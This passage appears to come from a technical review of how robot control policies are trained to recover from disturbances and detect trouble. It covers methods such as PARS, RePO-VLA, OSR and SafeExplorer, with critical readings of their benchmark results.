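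In tests of six kinds of policy on 51 simulated robot-arm tasks, PARS raised average success by 7 to 12 percentage points, for example from 58.0 to 66.9 per cent for a flow-based policy. The usual approach, which adds errors to the readings but keeps all 20 steps as the target, changed average success by only about 3 points in either direction.

The reported gains may be overstated, because Park and Lee report the best setting of PARS for each task. With 50 attempts per task and a true success rate of 60 per cent, picking the best of three equally good settings would add about 6 percentage points by chance if the same attempts were used to choose the setting and measure its success. The movements that the policies planned are more direct evidence. After training with PARS, four of the six kinds of policy planned movements back towards the demonstrations from off-course states that the original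 policies had reached. The two diffusion-based policies still moved away, but less than before.

In *RePO-VLA*, Liufu, Guo and colleagues (2026) use recordings in which a robot goes wrong and then recovers. In simulation, they inject errors into a planner's movements or let a trained policy fail, and the planner then completes the task. This produced 6,392 recoveries without human help. For real robots, they set up the errors by hand, and people steer the arms back on course.

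Copying a whole recording would teach the policy the mistake as well as the correction. Liufu and colleagues therefore first cut out the part that led to the mishap and treat the correction as a new episode. In a second stage they restore the full recordings but give every moment a label between 0 and 1. Successful actions and corrections get 1, and the movements that caused the mishap get 0. For an attempt that failed altogether, the label is:

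label = V × (1 − t/T)³

V measures how closely the attempt resembles successful ones, t is the current step and T is the length of the attempt. The label falls to an eighth of V by the halfway point, so a good approach to the object keeps a high label while the steps just before the failure get a low one. During training, the policy receives the label as an extra input. In use, that input is always 1, so the policy is steered towards the actions in the successful recordings and needs no separate way to detect trouble.

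Average success under deliberate disturbance rose from 20 to 75 per cent. The recovery data and the test errors came from the same benchmark, so the result mainly concerns kinds of mishap that training had covered.

### Costs

Recovery practice doesn't have to make a policy worse at its ordinary task. With the same three million steps, STA's humanoid walkers had a slightly higher average return from ordinary starts than ordinary SAC's, at 5,899 against 5,650. Wang and Liu's policy also improved in the usual kitchen. But humanoid walkers that practised from the states of 16 other agents fell in 2.7 per cent of their ordinary episodes, up from 0.6 per cent, and PPO agents did worse in their training grids with Explore-Go.

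The extra training time varies far more. Practising from the states of 16 other agents takes about 17 times as long as training one agent, because it requires training the other 16 first. Wang and Liu's final stage added 8 million steps to the original 10 million. Explore-Go spends part of every episode on steps the main policy never learns from, and with PPO it also needs a second network to explore. PARS needs no new interaction with the environment, but for some policies it must generate and correct sample plans during training.

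A policy that must both walk and get up may need a larger network, though perhaps not much larger. Rajeswaran and colleagues tried linear policies, which compute each torque as a weighted sum of the sensor readings. These could get up and move forward, but their gait was less efficient than that of more complex policies. A policy with 500 fixed, randomly generated features performed best, outperforming a full neural network.

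### What success after practice shows

Each of these methods turns some unknown states into known ones. In the earlier example of the leaning robot, the policy trained on leans of up to 1 recovered from 25 per cent of shocks that left the robot leaning anywhere between −12 and 12. If the engineer widens the training starts to leans of up to 6, and the new policy learns to apply a force of 0.7 to every lean above 1, it recovers from any lean below 7, which covers 58 per cent of the shocks.

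This does make the policy more resilient. But it would score perfectly on the trained range whether its limit was just above 6 or the physical maximum of 10, and depending on that limit, it would survive anywhere from 50 to 83 per cent of the shocks. Success in the trained range is evidence of coverage, but only tests on a family of disturbances left out of training can show whether the policy recovers from unforeseen ones.

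The methods differ in how far their tests went beyond what the policy had practised:

| Method | Practised | Tested |
|---|---|---|
| Floor starts (Rajeswaran and colleagues) | Varied postures, some on the floor | Pushes |
| STA (Lan and colleagues) | The agent's own past states | Other agents' states in mid-stride |
| Explore-Go (Weltevrede and colleagues) | Reachable states in the training grids | Grids with new combinations of doorways and goals |
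| Harmful starts (Wang and Liu) | Three kinds of change to a kitchen | The same three kinds |
| PARS (Park and Lee) | Small errors in the arm's readings | The policy's own drift |
| RePO-VLA (Liufu and colleagues) | Injected errors and policies' failures | Errors from the same benchmark |

The STA walkers succeeded in regions of the state space that their stored states did not seem to cover, so they had learned something more general than a list of postures. But takeovers involve no disturbance. Of the six, the 2017 push test comes closest to testing resilience against a family of disturbances absent from training, because the robots had practised getting up but had never been pushed during training. It used simple simulated robots and only one kind of push.

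## Detecting trouble and recovering during operation

Recovery training covers the disturbances its designers chose to include and may cover similar ones. A robot in use will eventually reach a state unlike any it has practised, and it will have to cope using the hardware and software it already has.

After a walking robot trips, its policy or a separate monitoring program has to detect that the robot is off course. The robot then has to reach a state that its policy can handle and resume the task. A robot can do one of these steps well and another badly. For example, it might get up smoothly but then leave behind the parcel it was carrying.

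### Noticing that something is wrong

The agent's own value estimate is the warning signal that needs the least extra computation, since many algorithms already produce one. STA, the training method of Lan and colleagues, uses low Q values to pick difficult starting states, and low Q values could also trigger an alarm during operation. On all three robots they examined, the average Q value was lower before failures than before successes, but the two sets of values overlap. The table gives averages and spreads for takeovers from other SAC agents.

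| Robot | Q before failure | Q before success |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 103 ± 136 | 305 ± 182 |
| Walker2d | 298 ± 135 | 394 ± 112 |
| Hopper | 337 ± 47 | 355 ± 29 |

If the spreads are standard deviations across individual states and the values are roughly normal, an alarm set halfway between the two humanoid averages would miss about 23 per cent of failures and go off in about 29 per cent of the states the humanoid could handle. On Hopper, the same rule would miss 42 per cent of failures and give false alarms in 38 per cent of manageable states, which is not much better than chance.

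It is also hard to choose one threshold for all situations. Humanoid walkers that successfully took over from PPO agents trained against observation errors had an average Q of 140, while those that failed after taking over from TD3 agents averaged 145.

Q is a network that learns mainly from the states the agent visits, so it may be least reliable in the states where a warning matters most. The humanoid walkers' estimates were too pessimistic in the takeovers that went well, while Witty and colleagues' Amidar agent overestimated its reward in every kind of altered state.

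Li, Zhao and colleagues instead trained a separate monitor by fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-4B, a vision-language model, to classify frames from recorded episodes. They labelled every frame before the annotated recovery point as normal and every frame from that point on as trouble. During operation, the monitor checks every step, and a single detection of trouble triggers an intervention.

On frames from 80 scenarios kept out of training, the RoboTwin monitor gave false alarms on 13 to 14 per cent of normal frames and missed 14 to 15 per cent of abnormal ones. Li, Zhao and colleagues also trained a monitor for LIBERO but report no error rates for it.

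A per-frame error rate can be a poor guide to errors over an episode. If false alarms were independent, a robot operating normally would have about a 50 per cent chance of triggering one within five steps. Errors on neighbouring frames are probably correlated, so the real figure should be lower.

The monitor's misses also seem to cluster. Every test episode began off course, so a monitor that missed 15 per cent of frames independently would have triggered in nearly all of them. This one triggered in 76 per cent of X-VLA's episodes and 83 per cent of LingBot-VLA's. The policy may have recovered quickly in some of the other episodes, but the monitor probably also missed certain situations from beginning to end.

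Within each recording, the frames labelled as trouble always come after the normal ones, so the monitor could score well partly by recognising the later stages of a task. Testing it on complete, successful episodes would show how much this matters.

### The state-recovery principle

An agent can also learn to return to familiar states without a separate mechanism to detect trouble. Jiang, Yao and Tan (2023), in *Recovering from Out-of-sample States via Inverse Dynamics in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that train only on a fixed set of recorded experience and so cannot learn by trial and error how to respond to a perturbation. Their state-recovery principle is that an agent should consider an action's immediate result as well as its long-term return, and prefer actions that lead back to states like those in the data.

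Their method, out-of-sample state recovery (OSR), works as follows:

1. Take a recorded state s, the action a and the next state s′.
2. Add a little random noise to s, but keep a and s′ unchanged. Mix these altered records with the originals.
3. Train an inverse dynamics model, I(a | s, s′). Given a state and the state that should follow it, this model predicts the action that leads from one to the other.
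4. Train the policy to choose actions with a high Q, with a penalty for differing from the inverse model: KL(I(a | s, s′) ‖ π(a | s)). KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Here s may be a recorded state or a noisy one.
5. In use, run the policy alone.

The inverse model only has to predict an action, which is much easier than predicting the whole next state with a forward model when a state consists of hundreds of numbers.

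The second step makes the inverse model learn partly from wrong answers, as the earlier example of the leaning robot shows. The robot's lean follows x′ = 1.1x + u. Suppose the data contain a lean of 0.5, a force of −0.15 and a next lean of 0.4. If noise changes the 0.5 to 0.6, the robot needs a force of −0.26 to reach 0.4. But the altered record still contains the force of −0.15, which would take the robot only to 0.51. The error grows with the noise, so the method is best suited to small displacements.

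Jiang, Yao and Tan tested their policies by making simulated robots take 5, 10 or 20 steps of random actions to imitate a knock. The table compares normalised scores with no random steps and with 20. OSR extends conservative Q-learning (CQL).

| Robot | CQL, no knock | CQL, knocked | OSR, no knock | OSR, knocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 62.4 | 42.1 | 94.7 | 91.7 |
| Walker2d | 98.7 | 52.0 | 114.3 | 110.1 |
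| Hopper | 111.0 | 54.4 | 113.1 | 106.1 |

On Hopper, CQL and OSR scored almost the same without a knock, but a knock cut CQL's score by about half and OSR's by only 6 per cent. The knocks are short and the robots' task is simply to keep moving, so they have little to resume once they regain their balance.

### Rewinding and correcting

Li, Zhao and colleagues used their LIBERO recovery scenarios to test two ways of helping π0.5, both with and without the monitor.

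| Procedure | Recovery rate |
|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 64.4% |
| Start 30 steps before the recovery point | 74.0% |
| Start at the recovery point; rewind 30 steps if the monitor triggers | 77.0% |
| Let a correction controller act for 30 steps, then return to π0.5 | 71.2% |
| Start with π0.5; use the correction controller if the monitor triggers | 75.5% |

The correction controller is a second version of π0.5, trained on other policies' successes. Li, Zhao and colleagues collected its data from training scenarios in which π0.5 recovered less than 40 per cent of the time and another policy did so more than 60 per cent of the time.

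They conclude that the monitor helps to identify when an intervention is useful. That is plausible, but the monitor added only 3 points to rewinding and 4 to correction. Chance could explain both gains, because the score of π0.5 alone has a margin of error of about ±5 points. In the rewinding test, the monitor also gives the policy something like a second try, because the simulator undoes up to 30 steps of the first.

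In an additional test, a human operator took over in 50 scenarios. The operator completed 82 per cent of the tasks when taking control immediately and 88 per cent when waiting for the monitor to trigger. The difference is only three scenarios, so it is weak evidence that waiting helps, but waiting did no obvious harm.

Rewinding is possible only in simulation, where the objects can be reset along with the arm. A real arm can retrace its movements, but a cup it knocked over stays on its side. The 74.0 and 77.0 per cent figures therefore show how much an earlier intervention might help, but an engineer could install only the correction controller on a real robot.

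### Handing over to a recovery policy

A robot can also switch to a second policy whose only job is recovery. In SafeExplorer, Daneshmand and colleagues combine a main policy that learns to walk with a recovery policy that they trained beforehand to stand upright. For the Go1, a four-legged robot, the switch depends on its distance from a normal standing pose:

D = √((z − 0.3)² + roll² + pitch²)

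Here z is the height of the body in metres, and the two tilt angles are in radians. The recovery policy takes over when D exceeds a limit and hands back control when D returns to within that limit. At normal height, a limit of 0.15 corresponds to a tilt of about nine degrees. This rule needs no learned monitor, but it can only detect trouble that shows up in height or tilt.

The aim was to reduce falls during training. Over a full simulated training run, the Go1 fell 830 times on average, compared with 17,458 times with ordinary PPO. Including the falls from training the recovery policy lowers the reduction from 21-fold to 2.8-fold, although several later runs can share one recovery policy.

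Designers can easily overestimate a recovery policy. Daneshmand and colleagues trained theirs from random joint angles, heights and tilts, and they caution that testing from such resets measures performance on states the designer sampled rather than those the walking policy reaches. For instance, their resets excluded face-down postures, which could occur in real exits from the safe region. They therefore recorded every exit during one training run per robot and ran the recovery policy from those states. It avoided a fall 99.8 per cent of the time on HalfCheetah, 97.0 per cent on Go1 and 91.3 per cent on Ant.

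They repeated this with a version of the main policy that did not imitate successful recoveries. On Ant, the same recovery policy avoided a fall only 70.4 per cent of the time. The size of the gap is uncertain because each version had only one run, but the gap suggests that a recovery policy's success depends on the states the main policy leaves it in. An engineer who changes the main policy should therefore test the recovery policy again.

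A poor recovery policy can be worse than none. On another simulated robot, Walker2D, weak recovery policies led to about three times as many falls as ordinary PPO and ruined task learning. Switching to a recovery policy makes sense only when it is more likely than the task policy to succeed from the current state.

Recovery also takes time, averaging about a quarter of a second on HalfCheetah and 8 seconds on Ant, whose episodes last at most 50 seconds. After recovering, a walking robot can continue from wherever it is, but a robot arm halfway through a task has to work out which steps it has already completed.

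### Changes in the middle of a task

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* tests several responses to mid-task changes on five of its 17 policies. In one experiment, the policy kept receiving the last image from before the change for about an eighth of the length of a normal attempt. In the others, the robot paused, replayed actions recorded in an undisturbed attempt, or returned to the pose it had before the change. The table gives success rates for π0.5.

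| Change | Carry on | Frozen image | Pause | Replay | Reset pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target object moves | 50.4% | 41.3% | 93.8% | 0.0% | 49.4% |
| Obstacle blocks the path | 21.1% | 41.3% | 91.3% | 16.9% | 20.6% |
| Camera moves | 16.3% | 38.8% | 93.1% | 98.8% | 15.0% |
| Camera frames drop or repeat | 88.8% | 86.3% | 93.1% | 99.4% | 93.8% |
| Carried object drops | 65.3% | 19.4% | 91.9% | 0.0% | 56.9% |
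| Robot's joints shift | 78.3% | 71.3% | 89.4% | 11.9% | 96.3% |

Live images mattered most when the robot dropped the object. But when an obstacle blocked the path, four of the five policies did better with a frozen image. Cosmos Policy succeeded 9.0 per cent of the time with live images and 50.0 per cent with frozen ones. These policies seem to have reacted to the obstacle in ways that made them fail more often, so better detection alone would not have helped them.

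*LIBERO-Pro2.0* summarises these results by subtracting the benefit of live images under ordinary conditions from their benefit after a change. The average is negative for all five policies, from −4.1 to −19.8 points, which means that live images helped less after the change, not that they were harmful. After the target moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded only 5.4 per cent of the time even with live images, so freezing them could lower its success rate by at most 5.4 points. Under ordinary conditions, freezing them lowered it by more than 50 points.

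Looking more often did not reliably help either. Across five kinds of change, the policies averaged 21.6 per cent when they carried out a whole chunk of actions before looking again, 24.1 per cent with half a chunk and 19.2 per cent with an eighth. Long chunks can delay a response, but these policies often lacked a good response regardless of the delay.

Replaying recorded actions worked almost perfectly for π0.5 when the camera was the only problem, because the objects were still in their recorded positions. Once the target had moved, replaying succeeded in less than 2 per cent of attempts for every policy.

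**Resetting the pose.** Moving the arm back helped when the disturbance had displaced the arm, raising π0.5's success rate from 78.3 to 96.3 per cent. It made little difference when the target had moved or an obstacle was in the way. Averaged over all 20 changes, it raised π0.5's success rate by only 0.7 percentage points, whereas rewinding the whole scene added almost 10 in Li, Zhao and colleagues' experiment. The comparison is rough because the two tests use different disturbances, but much of the benefit of rewinding may come from restoring the objects.

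Pausing is a sensible response to something temporary, such as a hand in front of the camera, but the results in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* are not good evidence that it helps with lasting changes. The results look too good. A pause doesn't move an obstacle or straighten a camera, yet π0.5 scored about as well after pausing as it did with no disturbance. For each of the five policies, the score was also exactly the same under ten different changes. This would make sense if the disturbance was no longer acting when the policy resumed, but *LIBERO-Pro2.0* does not explain it.

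A policy can also handle one kind of change well and almost always fail after another. LingBot-VA had the highest average under mid-task changes of the 17 policies, at 81.8 per cent. It succeeded in about 92 per cent of attempts when an obstacle blocked the path, but in about 1 per cent when the object it was carrying dropped. To recover from a drop, a policy has to go back a stage and pick the object up again.

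Two changes together can reduce success more than they would if their effects were independent. π0.5 succeeded 76.9 per cent of the time when the receiving object moved and 65.3 per cent when the carried object dropped. When both happened, it succeeded 22.9 per cent of the time, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected if the two difficulties were independent.

### When going back is the wrong aim

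Returning to familiar states works if the disturbance has moved the robot and changed nothing else. A walker that has stumbled on level ground can resume its usual gait because the ground is the same. But if a shelf has fallen across the corridor, returning to the familiar stretch before it doesn't help, because the robot will walk into the shelf again.

In some of the recovery scenarios tested by Li, Zhao and colleagues, earlier actions have changed the scene so that the original plan no longer fits. In the LIBERO scenarios of this kind where the arm still had to approach an object, all six policies had recovery rates 14 to 26 points below their overall rates. The results showed no such pattern when the arm was placing an object, though that group has only 11 scenarios.

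Returning to a familiar state can also waste progress. In Li, Mao and colleagues' study, the drones that overshot their goal were in an unfamiliar state because they were unusually close to finishing. Sending them back to a familiar starting position might have made the flight easier, but it would have undone most of the journey.

A better aim is to reach a state from which the policy can finish the task in the current scene, whether or not that state is familiar. Jiang, Yao and Tan partly allow for this, since their policy balances long-term return against staying close to the recorded data. But it estimates that return with a Q function trained on the old scene, which may still assign a high value to a route that no longer exists.

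An engineer can at least prevent an intervention from repeating endlessly. In Li, Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the monitor can trigger only once per episode, so it cannot loop, but it also cannot help with a second, unrelated mishap. A more flexible rule would allow several interventions and call a person if the same one failed twice in the same place.

Sometimes the robot only needs to learn another way to do the task. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports that π0.5 had an average success rate of 19.8 per cent when an obstacle blocked the path, either from the start or partway through. After fine-tuning on demonstrations that included such obstacles, it averaged 96.3 per cent on tasks left out of the fine-tuning. The same training raised its success rate after camera shifts only from 8.1 to 20.8 per cent.
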